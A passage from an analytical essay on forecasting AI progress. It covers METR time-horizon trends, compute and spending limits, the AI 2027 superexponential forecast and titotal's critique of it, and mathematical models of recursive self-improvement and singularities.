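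Whitfill and colleagues also tried a version in which each doubling of compute lengthens the horizon by less than the one before, as the flattening in their data might suggest. In that version, the delay in reaching a one-week horizon grew from two years to seven. Adding human researchers as an input had little effect, since halving compute growth then cut horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. Their main model leaves out AI labour, so it excludes any speed-up from AI systems improving algorithms without more compute.

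Horizons have since risen well above the trend used to project these dates. If the reported 40-hour horizon is right, horizons would reach one month by the end of 2027 even at the old pace, before OpenAI's projected slowdown begins. The slowdown would then mainly delay longer horizons.

The faster growth also raises doubts about the model. With a gain of 37% per doubling of effective compute, fivefold annual growth in training compute and threefold annual growth in efficiency imply that horizons double every 206 days, almost exactly what Kwa and colleagues measured for 2019 to 2025. A doubling time of 122 days would require effective compute to grow nearly 100-fold a year. If training compute is still growing fivefold a year, efficiency would have to grow about 20-fold, far above any estimate given earlier. More likely, newer training methods produce larger gains per doubling on the kind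 of task METR uses, or training compute has grown faster than outsiders can see. Either way, compute and horizons were less closely linked than the data up to 2025 suggested. A compute slowdown could still slow horizon growth, but from a faster starting rate.

### Whether spending can keep up

Worldwide AI chip sales are already growing more slowly than leading companies' compute. These companies have made up the difference by taking a larger share of the world's chips. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15% to 20% of operational AI compute at the end of 2025. If they started at 20% and quadrupled their compute every year while the world total tripled, they would have about 80% within five years. After that, their compute could grow little faster than the world total.

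Keeping up fourfold growth from then on would require AI capital spending to more than double every year, starting from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Even just doubling each year would bring it to $16 trillion in 2031, roughly 15% of today's world output. Epoch AI thinks this would be feasible only if AI dramatically accelerated economic growth. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) also mentions the possibility that developers "run out of GDP".

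Construction time is another constraint. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* (2025) estimated that each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year between planning a project and using it. Renting a few thousand chips takes almost no time, but building a large data centre takes one to three years, and a new chip factory takes four to five. Investors who want to see returns before committing more money therefore have to wait longer at each stage. By this estimate, a trillion-dollar cluster would arrive around 2035 instead of 2030. Epoch AI acknowledged the effect could be smaller, because companies can start on permits early or pay to build faster. The largest data centres don't show a slowdown yet. According to Epoch AI, the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

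Announced spending is the strongest evidence that growth will continue in the near term. EconoTimes' *Four Tech Giants Forecast Up to $740 Billion in 2026 Capital Spending* (2026) reports that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft plan capital spending of $720 billion to $740 billion in 2026. That is about three times their spending two years earlier, according to International Business Times' *Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle* (2026), and Alphabet expects another significant rise in 2027. Analysts have also been too cautious. They raised their estimates of the big cloud companies' 2027 spending by nearly 90% in the first ten months of 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Google, Microsoft, Amazon face investor pressure to justify massive AI spending* (2026).

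Still, spending that triples in two years grows about 1.7-fold a year. With chips improving 1.49-fold a year, that pays for about 2.5 times as much new compute each year as the year before, which matches the growth in chip sales. The true figure may be lower, because part of the money goes on higher component prices. The announced plans therefore support rapid growth in compute, but not fivefold growth for the whole industry.

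Investors may not tolerate even that. PYMNTS's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff* (2026) found that five companies, the same four plus Oracle, spent $230.4 billion in their latest quarter. That was more than twice as much as a year earlier and $31.8 billion more than their operations brought in. In a November Bank of America survey, 52% of fund managers expected at least one of the large AI spenders to announce a cut within six months. Customers were more committed, as none of the 180 senior technology executives PYMNTS surveyed at large American companies planned to reduce their AI budget.

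### What progress would look like with flat spending

Vladimir Nesov, in the 2025 forum post *Slowdown After 2028*, worked out what happens to training compute when spending stops growing. He compared the systems used to train leading models, from GPT-4's roughly 24,000 chips in 2022 to an OpenAI site planned for 2026 with 400,000 to 500,000 much faster chips. The systems' speed was rising 3.55-fold a year and their cost 2.35-fold. At that pace, a single training system would cost $140 billion in 2028, which he thought barely plausible, and $770 billion in 2030, which he thought unlikely unless AI had become far more capable by then.

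Once the budget stops growing, training compute grows only through better chips, and its growth falls to 1.4-fold a year. Training compute would double 11 times between 2022 and 2028, growing about 2,000-fold, and the next 11 doublings would take another 22 years. Nesov also expected developers to run short of natural text. A 2028 model of a common design might need 1,400 trillion word fragments of training data, and developers could supply that much only by repeating the available text many times.

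Under the post, one commenter described logarithmic progress as a slog that gets exponentially more expensive but never quite plateaus. Commenters also disputed the size of the slowdown. One broke compute growth down into chip production and chip quality, instead of money and price, and expected compute to grow 1.56-fold a year after the slowdown. At that rate, the next 11 doublings would take about 17 years.

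Nesov's figures cover only raw compute. *Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI Scaling Series* adds efficiency, and argues that even if AI investment levelled off as a share of GDP, better algorithms (threefold a year) and better chips (1.4-fold a year) would still multiply effective compute by ten every 1.6 years, which it calls "continued immense growth". A forecaster could also call this a marked slowdown, since progress at these growth rates is 53% of its earlier pace in the table above. The pace would be much lower if efficiency gains depend on compute.

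Efficiency gains may also depend on data. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites an argument that most algorithmic progress is really progress in data. If so, a shortage of good data could limit efficiency. But efficiency could also keep growing, because developers are only beginning to learn how to build better practice environments for AI systems.

Toby Ord expects a slowdown for a different reason. Developers have increasingly relied on reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and gets rewarded for correct results. It could grow quickly while it used only a small part of the available compute. In February 2026 he wrote in *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* that reinforcement learning had room to grow about tenfold before it used as much compute as the initial training on text, and perhaps another tenfold after that. He therefore expected only "a bit of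 slowdown" in 2026 and "appreciable slowing in 2027+". He suggested that scaling might become about half as important, but declined to predict that progress would run at half speed, because developers might find new things to scale.

Ord also told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that halving a language model's remaining error takes a million times as much compute. Fogelson and colleagues give a much lower figure, about 90 times, for error on whole answers. But a poor return on compute doesn't by itself make progress slow down. If effective compute grows 15-fold a year, the error halves every 5.1 years on Ord's figure and every 1.7 years on theirs, and it keeps halving at that pace until the growth in compute changes.

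### How soon a slowdown would show

A slowdown in compute growth may take years to slow the improvement of AI abilities. In Whitfill and colleagues' model, algorithmic progress adjusts to a new growth rate with a half-life of months, or slightly longer in a slowdown. One commenter on Nesov's post expected a much longer lag, because companies take time to learn how to use the compute they already have. He thought that if compute growth slowed sharply by 2029, progress would not be obviously slower until 2031 or 2032. He also guessed, with low confidence, that if companies stopped adding both compute and staff, algorithmic progress would take two or three years to fall to half its rate.

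Growth in global chip sales has already slowed once without an obvious effect on AI progress. The computing power sold each quarter grew about sixfold a year in 2023 and has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, but they aren't statistically significant and may reflect a lull before new chips arrive. The best ECI score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI introduced the first models trained to reason at length. The leading companies' growing share of chips and the new training methods could both have hidden any effect of the slowdown.

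Time horizons could hide a slowdown for longer. Ord pointed out that they may keep rising because companies use more compute to run their models, a cost that METR's measure largely leaves out. Running models is also getting more efficient. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Ord added that reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check the answer, so benchmark scores can keep improving while other abilities lag behind.

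## Extrapolating doubling times that shrink

Slower growth in computing power would lengthen METR's doubling times, but some forecasters expect them to shorten, even if AI does not help with the research, because they think each doubling of task length is easier than the one before. The best-documented forecast of this kind is in *AI 2027*, a month-by-month scenario from April 2025 in which AI takes over coding at a leading developer in early 2027.

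### The AI 2027 model

*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) estimates when a leading AI company would have a "superhuman coder". Each copy of this AI system would code 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer, and 5% of the company's computing power would be enough to run 30 copies for every research engineer it has.

The simpler of their two methods extends METR's trend until the horizon is long enough for such a system. It uses the 80% horizon and starts at 15 minutes, METR's figure for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The initial doubling time is 4.5 months, a compromise between the 7 months METR had found for 2019 to 2025 and faster recent trends, including 3.5 months since 2024. Jurkovic set the threshold at 1.5 working months, or 250 hours. Lifland thought six months would be enough on real work timed against the best people. He set the threshold on METR's scale at 10 working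 years, or 20,000 hours, to allow for the differences in tasks and timings.

Neither forecaster was sure of the curve's shape. Lifland gave a 45% chance to a constant doubling time, 45% to doublings that each take 10% less time than the last, and 10% to doublings that each take 10% more. Jurkovic's figures were 50%, 40% and 10%. For all three shapes, the model also included a speed-up from AI helping with research. Both forecasters' median dates for the superhuman coder were in 2027, with 80% ranges of 2025 to 2039 for Lifland and 2025 to 2033 for Jurkovic.

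Their other method starts from a benchmark of AI research tasks and adds estimates of how long it will take to overcome several further hurdles. It depends much less on the shape of the horizon curve, and Lifland trusted it more.

### When the curve reaches infinity

Lifland and Jurkovic described the 10% rule in words and implemented it in code. In *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models* (June 2025), the pseudonymous computational physicist titotal turned it into a formula for the horizon at any date.

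Let H₀ be the starting horizon, T₀ the first doubling time and a the fraction by which each doubling is shorter than the last. The waiting-time formula for shrinking doublings says that n of them take t = T₀(1 − (1 − a)ⁿ)/a. Rearranging it gives the number of doublings completed by time t:

(1 − a)ⁿ = 1 − at/T₀

n = ln(1 − at/T₀) / ln(1 − a)

The horizon is H₀·2ⁿ, so:

H(t) = H₀ (1 − at/T₀)^(ln 2 / ln(1 − a))

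With the AI 2027 values and t in months, this becomes 15 minutes × (1 − t/45)^(−6.58). The exponent is negative, so the horizon rises as the bracket shrinks and becomes infinite when the bracket reaches zero, at t = T₀/a. With these values, that is 45 months, or January 2029 for a start in April 2025. The formula has no meaning after that point, and when titotal entered 2030, the result was a negative number with an imaginary part.

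After n doublings, the next one takes T₀(1 − a)ⁿ, which equals T₀ − at, where t is the time elapsed. With a = 0.1, the doubling time therefore falls by a tenth of a month every month. It reaches zero at t = T₀/a, a date that does not depend on the starting horizon or the threshold.

| Date | Length of next doubling | Horizon with shrinking doublings | Horizon with constant 4.5-month doublings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
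| April 2025 | 4.5 months | 15 minutes | 15 minutes |
| April 2026 | 3.3 months | 1.9 hours | 1.6 hours |
| April 2027 | 2.1 months | 38 hours | 10 hours |
| April 2028 | 0.9 months | 5 working years | 64 hours |
| October 2028 | 9 days | 6,800 working years | 161 hours |
| January 2029 | 0 | infinite | 256 hours |

The curve becomes so steep that the choice of threshold has little effect on the forecast date. Lifland's threshold is 80 times as high as Jurkovic's, but the curve reaches it in May 2028, only eight months after it reaches Jurkovic's. With a constant doubling time, the gap would be more than two years. These dates leave out the speed-up from AI research and the model's smaller adjustments.

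### titotal's objections and the reply

The date when the curve reaches infinity depends entirely on two numbers. One is the 10% by which each doubling time shrinks, and titotal objected that Lifland and Jurkovic had picked it without explaining why or giving a range of uncertainty. If each doubling is instead 5% shorter than the last, the date moves from January 2029 to October 2032, and if each is 20% shorter, it moves to February 2027.

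To show how little the starting level matters, titotal cited a Reddit user who reran the simulation from 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes. The most likely arrival date for the superhuman coder was still mid-2026. The median moved to 2035 because about half of the simulated futures used a constant doubling time, and 15 nanoseconds is 36 doublings below 15 minutes. With shrinking doubling times, starting 60 billion times lower delays Lifland's threshold by only eight months.

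Lifland and his colleagues replied that this test should have slowed the doublings as well as lowering the starting point. In their view, how easy a doubling is depends on how capable AI already is, not on the date. By their rule, if AI could only manage 15-nanosecond tasks, the first doubling would take about 16 years, and reaching 15 minutes would take roughly 160 years.

The curve is not absurd if the doubling time is tied to the starting horizon. But the forecast then depends heavily on the doubling time at the present horizon, which METR's data didn't establish. The predicted horizon becomes infinite in March 2028 if the current doubling time is 3.5 months, and in February 2031 if it is 7 months.

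titotal also pointed out that "superexponential" covers infinitely many curves. A rival curve, which titotal calls "quadexp", lets the number of doublings per year rise by a constant amount each year. titotal fitted it and the AI 2027 type of curve to METR's data, with three adjustable numbers in each, and could see almost no difference in fit. By 2030 one of them gives an infinite horizon and the other a horizon of a few months. Both have shrinking doubling times, but the doublings on the rival curve never shrink fast enough to add up to a finite wait.

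titotal used six curves, each supported by a plausible argument about which data to trust. Five gave dates for the superhuman coder ranging from mid-2026 to 2035, while the sixth levelled off at a horizon of 10 hours and never reached that milestone. titotal endorsed none of the six. Lifland and his colleagues agreed with this part of the critique, but they thought an imperfect model was still better than unaided intuition.

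They disagreed with most of the rest. They paid titotal $500 for finding mistakes. The largest was an error in how the code handled AI's help with research. Correcting it moved the time-horizon method's median back by about nine months. The correction also made the shrinking curve fit METR's earlier data better, though they admitted this was luck, because they hadn't checked the fit before publishing.

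They also apologised for a chart that had circulated with the scenario. Its caption said that each doubling got 15% easier, while the model used 10%, and its curve didn't come from the model. The curve also mistakenly made each doubling of the horizon's logarithm 15% easier, rather than each doubling of the horizon itself.

### What changed in May 2025

Lifland had revised the model before titotal's critique appeared, mostly in response to another critic, Peter Johnson. In the new version, doubling times have a 25% chance of starting to shrink immediately and a growing chance of starting to shrink as horizons get longer. This moved the median of the time-horizon method back by about five months. titotal found the change odd, because the total chance that doubling times would shrink at some point rose to around 90%. A recent speed-up also isn't evidence for a curve that is still exponential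 today.

Lifland gave the 10% an uncertainty range too, which moved the median by only about a month. The number could still matter, because a range centred on the old value mostly widens the spread of dates, whereas a different central value would shift them all.

The largest change, 13 months, came from a better treatment of diminishing returns in AI research. Lifland and Jurkovic report that the changes together moved Lifland's median from August 2027 to February 2029 for the time-horizon method, and from December 2028 to March 2030 for the other method. After the later correction to the code, the time-horizon median became November 2029, and the chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to 30%.

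### Whether long tasks need new skills

The case for shrinking doubling times rests largely on the intuition that each doubling of task length requires fewer new skills than the last. A person who can complete a one-month project has already learned to plan, divide up the work, and notice and fix mistakes. A two-month project needs more of the same, whereas going from a one-day task to a two-day task may require more new skills.

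Under the 10% rule, the doubling that starts at one month should take 37% less time than the one that starts at one day, because a working month is about 4.4 doublings longer than a working day. Lifland and Jurkovic also suggested that going from one week to one year might be half as hard as going from one hour to one week, and titotal confirmed that this roughly matches a 10% reduction per doubling.

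But titotal doubted the premise, especially for language models, which learn from examples. There are many tutorials and worked solutions for short tasks but few for long ones. An amateur might get through a one-week programming job by following tutorials and copying code, while a one-year job requires years of experience.

Jacob Hilton, whose lottery model of task length was described earlier, also rejects the intuition. In *Jacob Hilton's Shortform*, he compares it to predicting that chess programs would improve ever faster once they mastered general skills such as tactics, which he says didn't happen. He also suspects that a project of ten million person-years is harder than ten separate projects of one million, because someone has to combine ten very intricate parts.

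One of the AI 2027 forecasters replied that the chess comparison fails because programs at the top of the scale may be close to perfect play. He found it very hard to believe that going from one million years to ten million would take as much effective compute as going from one hour to ten. He argued that a programmer who can make steady progress for a million years needs hardly any new skill to continue for nine million more.

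That may well be right for a horizon of a million years, but the forecast depends on horizons between 15 minutes and 10 years. Lifland later tested his intuitions by estimating how hard the doublings were at various lengths before checking what his estimates implied for the model. They implied that the 10% rule was too aggressive at short horizons compared with long ones. He expected doublings to become substantially easier once horizons reached somewhere between weeks and months. He didn't consider his estimates strong evidence, but he gave them some weight because there was so little other evidence.

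Existing measurements give little support to the intuition that doublings get easier. Doublings did get easier in the flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found in METR's data, from about 2 to 30 minutes, but they got harder again after that. In Whitfill and colleagues' data, the relationship between compute and horizons flattened somewhat at the top, but it should have steepened if doublings were getting easier. Neither result covers tasks that take weeks or months, where Lifland expects the change.

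Hilton offers a theoretical reason to expect a constant doubling time. When a task is twice as long, an AI in training gets feedback half as often, so the task should take about twice as much compute to learn. Exponential growth in compute would then produce exponential growth in horizons. However, the argument measures a task's length by how much work the AI does before it gets feedback, and Hilton calls it a speculative assumption that the time a human needs grows in step with that work.

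### Whether an AI can have an infinite horizon

An AI that is better than people at every task, however long, would have an infinite time horizon. A horizon that doubles at regular intervals is always finite, so the doublings must speed up at some point if such an AI ever arrives. METR's *Time horizon limitations* (2026) calls this a good argument for eventual superexponential growth.

The argument depends on what counts as success. METR scores an AI on whether it completes a task, not on whether it outperforms people. People also fail more often as tasks get longer, so an AI could outperform them at every length and still succeed less than 50% of the time at some lengths. Lifland and Jurkovic acknowledged this in their original forecast and were unsure how much the argument supported their curve.

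Hilton objects that an infinite horizon requires unrealistic reliability. If an AI has a 99% chance of completing a million-year task, it should have only about a 90% chance of completing ten such tasks in a row, and a single ten-million-year task is presumably harder than that. The success curves proposed by Ord, Hamilton, Hilton and METR fall towards zero as tasks get longer, so they all give a finite horizon. An infinite horizon requires a success rate that levels off above 50% or rises with task length.

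Lifland and his colleagues thought such curves more likely than not for an AI with better long-term planning than people. They imagined human programmers working 100 times faster than normal, who could make 100 separate attempts in the time allowed for one. If each attempt had a 2% chance of success, and the programmers could recognise a success, they would complete the task 87% of the time. The example makes a very high success rate on long tasks easier to imagine, but it doesn't prove that the horizon is infinite, because the chance per attempt could keep falling as tasks get longer.

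Commenters on Hilton's post also pointed out that longer tasks are more likely to contain an ambiguity or error that makes them impossible, which would limit the measured horizon of even a perfect AI. One of the forecasters said his best guess was that AI systems able to do everything people can would have infinite horizons on a set of tasks without such faults. He accepted that Hilton's point about reliability was the main reason to doubt this.

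Even if the horizon eventually becomes infinite, we can't infer from this when doubling times will start to shrink. They could stay constant until the horizon reaches 50 years and then collapse within months. A forecaster interested in 250-hour tasks would then see ordinary exponential growth. Lifland and his colleagues think such an abrupt change is unlikely and expect doubling times to start shrinking earlier, but this is a judgement about AI development and doesn't follow from the horizon becoming infinite.

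### What the recent shortening shows

Lifland and Jurkovic also listed the recent drop in METR's doubling time as evidence that successive doublings take less time, but they warned that the shorter doubling time was based on few data points.

A single change from a slower pace to a faster one fits several explanations. Doubling times may be shrinking steadily, progress may have switched once to a faster constant pace, or the faster pace may be temporary. Hilton favours the last explanation because compute for reinforcement learning can't keep growing so quickly once it costs as much as older methods. Ord expects a slowdown for much the same reason. Another new method might bring another burst, but we can't tell from the size of this one how often that will happen.

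Lifland and Jurkovic's original write-up also argued that companies had shortened the delay between finishing a model and releasing it. titotal noticed that this counts against their case, because a shrinking delay makes progress look faster than it was. If an early model came out seven months after its developer finished it and a recent one after one month, the release dates are closer together than the completion dates. Lifland agreed to remove the argument.

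Changes in METR's analysis have only slightly weakened the evidence that the doubling time is shrinking. METR says its results have become more sensitive to choices in the analysis as AI systems complete more of its tasks. But the March 2026 correction lowered recent time horizons by at most about a third of a doubling, which is far too little to explain a fall in the doubling time from 196 days to 89.

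Later figures don't settle whether doubling times are shrinking either. For the year to November 2026, the 10% rule implies an average doubling time of about 3.3 months, compared with 4.5 months if the original pace had held. The press report from that month gave 3.6 months, which is closer to the shrinking curve, but a faster constant pace would explain it equally well.

Hilton thinks it unreasonable to give more than about 5% weight to a superexponential fit of METR's data. He does expect faster growth eventually, from AI speeding up its own development, and he would allow for a wide range of slopes in the near future. But he objects to extrapolating the rate at which the trend has steepened. He would instead extend an exponential fitted to a period about as long as the forecast, using one year of data to forecast one year ahead and five years of data to forecast five years ahead.

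The AI 2027 forecaster who replied to him mostly agreed about the data. He thought the data hardly distinguished between exponential and superexponential growth, and he gave weight to the latter because of the conceptual arguments. Jonas Moss's refit of METR's results, *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, supports this assessment. The curves Moss compared scored nearly the same at predicting results held out of the fit, but their forecasts differed greatly.

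The 40% to 45% probability that Lifland and Jurkovic gave to shrinking doubling times was a judgement about long tasks, expressed as a curve. Lifland has since said that it should have been higher, citing the same conceptual arguments. Anyone who doesn't share his intuitions will find little reason in METR's data to adopt that number.

### Possible cases in software and mathematics

If doublings get easier, the effect should appear first on tasks where an AI can check its own work. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* concludes that 50% horizons are already well into superexponential growth on software tasks with easily verified results. An AI with good tests can keep finding and fixing its mistakes, so poor judgement slows the project but doesn't ruin it.

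This is a plausible exception to the calculation of how errors accumulate, which assumes that a single mistake makes the whole task fail. The exception might not apply to work without reliable tests.

AI's progress in mathematics has made Hilton less sure of his position. In a 2026 follow-up post, he quotes Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, who had noticed that the time humans needed for the problems AI could solve was growing about tenfold a year. That time rose from five seconds for school arithmetic to a minute for harder competition problems, 10 minutes for a qualifying exam for the American olympiad team, and 100 minutes for problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. The next step would have been about 15 hours. Brown therefore expected AI to take until perhaps 2028 to solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of a handful of famous open questions, but he says AI solved one much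 sooner.

Some mathematicians spend thousands of hours on a single problem. An increase from 100 minutes to 2,000 hours is about 10 doublings, which should take three years at a growth rate of tenfold a year. Hilton says that if a careful study confirmed a break from this trend, it would be substantial evidence against his view and would change how soon he expects AI to surpass people in other fields.

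Such a study would have to deal with strong selection effects, because successes get announced and nobody knows how many similar problems AI has tried and failed to solve. The examples also use different success rates, since solving one famous problem doesn't show that AI can solve half of all problems that hard. One commenter who held the success rate near 83% dated the one-minute problems to September 2024, the 10-minute problems to that December and the olympiad problems to July 2025. On those dates, the first tenfold increase took three months and the next took seven, so the doubling time grew.

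### The AI Futures Model

In December 2025 Lifland and his colleagues replaced both AI 2027 methods with a single model, the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025). It predicts full automation of coding about three to five years later than its predecessor did, largely because it assumes less help from AI before then.

It keeps the rule of shrinking doublings but applies it to effective compute instead of time, with a central value of 8% instead of 10%. Each doubling of the horizon therefore needs 8% less growth in effective compute, measured in factors of ten, than the one before. The horizon becomes infinite at a fixed amount of effective compute, and the date depends on how quickly developers reach that amount.

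Suppose effective compute grows 15-fold a year and the horizon currently doubles every 122 days. The next doubling then requires effective compute to grow by 0.39 factors of ten. Dividing this by 0.08 gives the total growth needed for the horizon to become infinite, 4.9 factors of ten, which would take 4.2 years. If growth in effective compute immediately slowed to sixfold a year, it would take 6.3 years. On the original curve, a slowdown in compute growth did not change the date unless the forecaster changed the doubling time by hand.

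The forecast still depends mostly on the shape of the curve. One user who set the new model so that every doubling was equally hard got a forecast of full coding automation in 2042. In January 2026 METR described the model as highly sensitive to how superexponential growth will be, and noted that there is little data on this. That data would have to come from tasks that take months or years, far longer than any in METR's suite at the time.

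## When AI progress feeds back into its own rate

The AI 2027 curve bends upward because its forecasters assumed that each doubling of task length is easier than the last, whether or not AI helps with the research. If AI does help, the curve also bends upward because more capable AI speeds up further progress.

In 1965, the mathematician I. J. Good described the extreme case, a machine that far surpasses people at every intellectual activity. Such a machine would also surpass them at designing machines, so it could design a better one, and Good thought that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* shows why it might not, since each improvement may be harder to find than the one before. Progress speeds up only if the gain in research ability outweighs the extra difficulty.

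### The power-law equation

A common model makes the rate proportional to a power of the level:

dA/dt = kA^r

Here A is the level of AI ability, k sets the initial pace, and r is the strength of the feedback. Each time A doubles, the rate goes up by a factor of 2^r.

When r is 0, the level has no effect on the rate, so growth is linear. When r is 1/2, the level has to quadruple before the rate doubles, which gives quadratic growth. When r is 1, the rate rises in proportion to the level, so growth is exponential. When r is above 1, the percentage growth rate rises with the level, and the model has a finite-time singularity, a date at which the level becomes infinite.

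If the level starts at 1, the solution for every r except 1 is:

A(t) = (1 − (r − 1)kt)^(−1/(r − 1))

When r is above 1, the bracket shrinks to zero at t = 1/((r − 1)k), the date of the singularity. When r is below 1, the bracket grows with time, so there is no singularity. In the table, k is 0.1, so all four curves initially grow at 10% a year.

| Year | r = 0 | r = 1/2 | r = 1 | r = 3/2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
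| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| 10 | 2.0 | 2.3 | 2.7 | 4.0 |
| 15 | 2.5 | 3.1 | 4.5 | 16 |
| 19 | 2.9 | 3.8 | 6.7 | 400 |
| 20 | 3.0 | 4.0 | 7.4 | infinite |

The exponent r also determines how doubling times change, because each doubling takes 2^(1 − r) times as long as the one before. Each doubling takes 29% less time than the last if r is 3/2, and 41% more if r is 1/2. The AI 2027 rule gives the same curve as an r of about 1.15.

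### Why the exponent is 1 + λ − β

Models of AI research often borrow their exponent from a 1995 model of innovation by the economist Charles Jones. Whitfill and colleagues used a version of it in which the input was compute for experiments. With research labour L as the input, it is:

dA/dt = δ·L^λ·A^(1−β)

The constant δ is the productivity of each researcher. The exponent λ, which is at most 1, measures the loss from working in parallel. Doubling the number of researchers doubles progress if λ is 1, but multiplies it by only about 1.4 if λ is 0.5, because researchers duplicate one another's work and have to coordinate. The exponent β measures how much harder ideas become to find as A grows. With a fixed number of researchers, every doubling of A divides its growth rate by 2^β, so even exponential growth requires a growing workforce.

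Now suppose that AI does all the research, and let A be its computational efficiency, meaning the amount of research labour a unit of compute provides. With an amount of compute C, the total labour is:

L = C·A

Substituting this into Jones's equation gives:

dA/dt = δ·(C·A)^λ·A^(1−β) = δ·C^λ·A^(1+λ−β)

If compute stays constant, this is the same power law with r = 1 + λ − β, so growth is faster than exponential when λ is larger than β. Suppose λ is 0.7 and β is 0.5. When efficiency doubles, the larger AI workforce does 1.62 times as much useful research, but a given percentage improvement becomes 1.41 times as hard to find. The growth rate therefore rises by 15%. If β is 0.9 instead, the growth rate falls by 13%.

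In this model, the AI researchers become more numerous but not more intelligent, so Ord calls the result an efficiency or labour explosion rather than an intelligence explosion. He regards it as something of a lower bound, since AI could also work on making itself more intelligent.

### Estimates of the feedback

In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) ask whether AI progress could keep accelerating through better software alone, on a fixed stock of chips. They illustrate the question with a toy model in which a single AI researcher writes one paper a month. Two papers double its efficiency, so the same chips can then run two researchers.

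If each doubling needs three times as many papers as the last (2, 6, 18), the doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress keeps slowing. If each needs only one and a half times as many (2, 3, 4.5), the doublings take 2, 1.5 and 1.1 months, and the whole infinite series takes eight months. If each needs twice as many, every doubling takes two months, because the workforce doubles too.

To find out which case is more realistic, Eth and Davidson look at how many times software efficiency has doubled for each doubling of the total research effort put into it. They also call this number r, but it differs from the exponent in the power law. In Jones's terms it is roughly λ/β, so in the example with λ at 0.7 and β at 0.5, it is 1.4, while the exponent is 1.2. Both numbers pass 1 when λ equals β.

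| Field | Software doublings per doubling of research |
| --- | --- |
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Reinforcement learning (data needed) | 1.6 |
| Solvers for logic problems | 3.5 |
| Algorithms in general | about 4 |

Epoch AI produced all of these estimates except the last, which is a rough calculation by Eth and Davidson in which the median algorithm improved by 28% a year while the number of programmers grew by about 7%. Eth and Davidson consider image recognition the most relevant of Epoch AI's fields, but its estimate has a 90% range of 0.8 to 2.4. It also measures how efficiently developers can train a model, while the size of an AI workforce depends on how efficiently they can run one.

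Eth and Davidson raise the estimate to between 1 and 4, to allow for new abilities and for improvements made after the main training. They then lower it to between 0.5 and 2, because researchers had growing amounts of compute for experiments throughout this past progress. With a fixed stock of chips, AI researchers might not be able to run enough experiments. But better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs, and small experiments can be informative. For example, OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute.

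The final range extends well to either side of the break-even point. Suppose the first doubling after full automation takes a month. With a return of 0.7, each later doubling takes 35% longer than the one before, and software improves about 30-fold in a little under a year. With a return of 3, each doubling takes 63% as long as the last, and the modelled level of software becomes infinite in under three months. Eth and Davidson don't expect this to happen literally, because the return must eventually fall to zero as software approaches physical limits.

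### Faster than exponential, but never infinite

In a power law, any growth faster than exponential ends in a singularity. Ord shows that this is a peculiarity of the formula. Suppose the rate is some other function of the level, f(A), that always stays positive. Climbing a small step dA takes a time of dA/f(A), so the time needed to reach infinity is the sum over all the steps:

t* = ∫ dA/f(A), from the starting level to infinity

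The model has a singularity only if this integral is finite. For a power law, the integral is finite whenever r is above 1. For f(A) = A·log A it is infinite, even though the growth rate, log A, keeps rising. With natural logarithms and a starting level A₀ above 1, the solution is a double exponential:

A(t) = A₀^(e^t)

Starting from 10, the level reaches about 520 after one unit of time, 24 million after two, and more than 10²⁰ after three. It eventually exceeds every ordinary exponential but remains finite at all times.

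Such an equation might apply if A is the number of AI researchers and each one's productivity rises with the logarithm of that number, because they learn a little from one another. Ord considers this a narrow case. Squaring the log A term brings the singularity back, and if ideas became slightly harder to find, growth could easily stop being superexponential.

### Improvement takes place in rounds

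The case for a singularity becomes weaker once the model allows for the time each improvement takes. A developer trains a model, the model helps to build its successor, and only then can the successor start contributing. If Aₙ is the level after n such rounds, then:

Aₙ₊₁ = Aₙ + f(Aₙ)

One example is f(A) = A², with a starting level of 1 and time in years. If improvement is continuous, the level becomes infinite after exactly one year. If improvement comes in year-long rounds, the first six levels are 1, 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442. This is far faster than exponential growth, but the level is still finite at any given date, because only finitely many rounds come before it and each adds a finite amount.

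Ord calls the length of a round the generation time and proves that a singularity occurs exactly when the generation times add up to a finite total and the gains add up to an infinite one. Generation times of 1, 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 of a year, and so on, add up to two years, so infinitely many rounds fit into that time. Generation times of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4 of a year, and so on, also shrink towards zero, but too slowly for their total to be finite.

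A singularity requires both conditions. If the rounds shrink too slowly, no gain per round is large enough to produce one. Adding a single point per round is sufficient if the rounds shrink fast enough.

Shrinking doubling times are therefore not enough to produce a singularity. In the example with year-long rounds, the level rises 1,807-fold in the fifth round, so it doubles every 34 days on average. Later doubling times approach zero, but the level stays finite at every date because each round still lasts a year.

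In 1985, the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described a case in which the rounds do shrink fast enough. Computing speeds had been doubling at regular intervals, say every two years. Suppose AI systems running on these computers take over the research that produces the doublings. The first doubling takes two years. The AI researchers then run twice as fast, so the second takes one year, the third six months, and so on:

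2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 4 years

This corresponds to a power law with an r of 2, which requires λ to be 1 (researchers lose nothing by working in parallel) and β to be 0 (ideas never get harder to find). Ord points out that in reality, faster chips have required more and more researchers and capital.

### A floor under the length of a round

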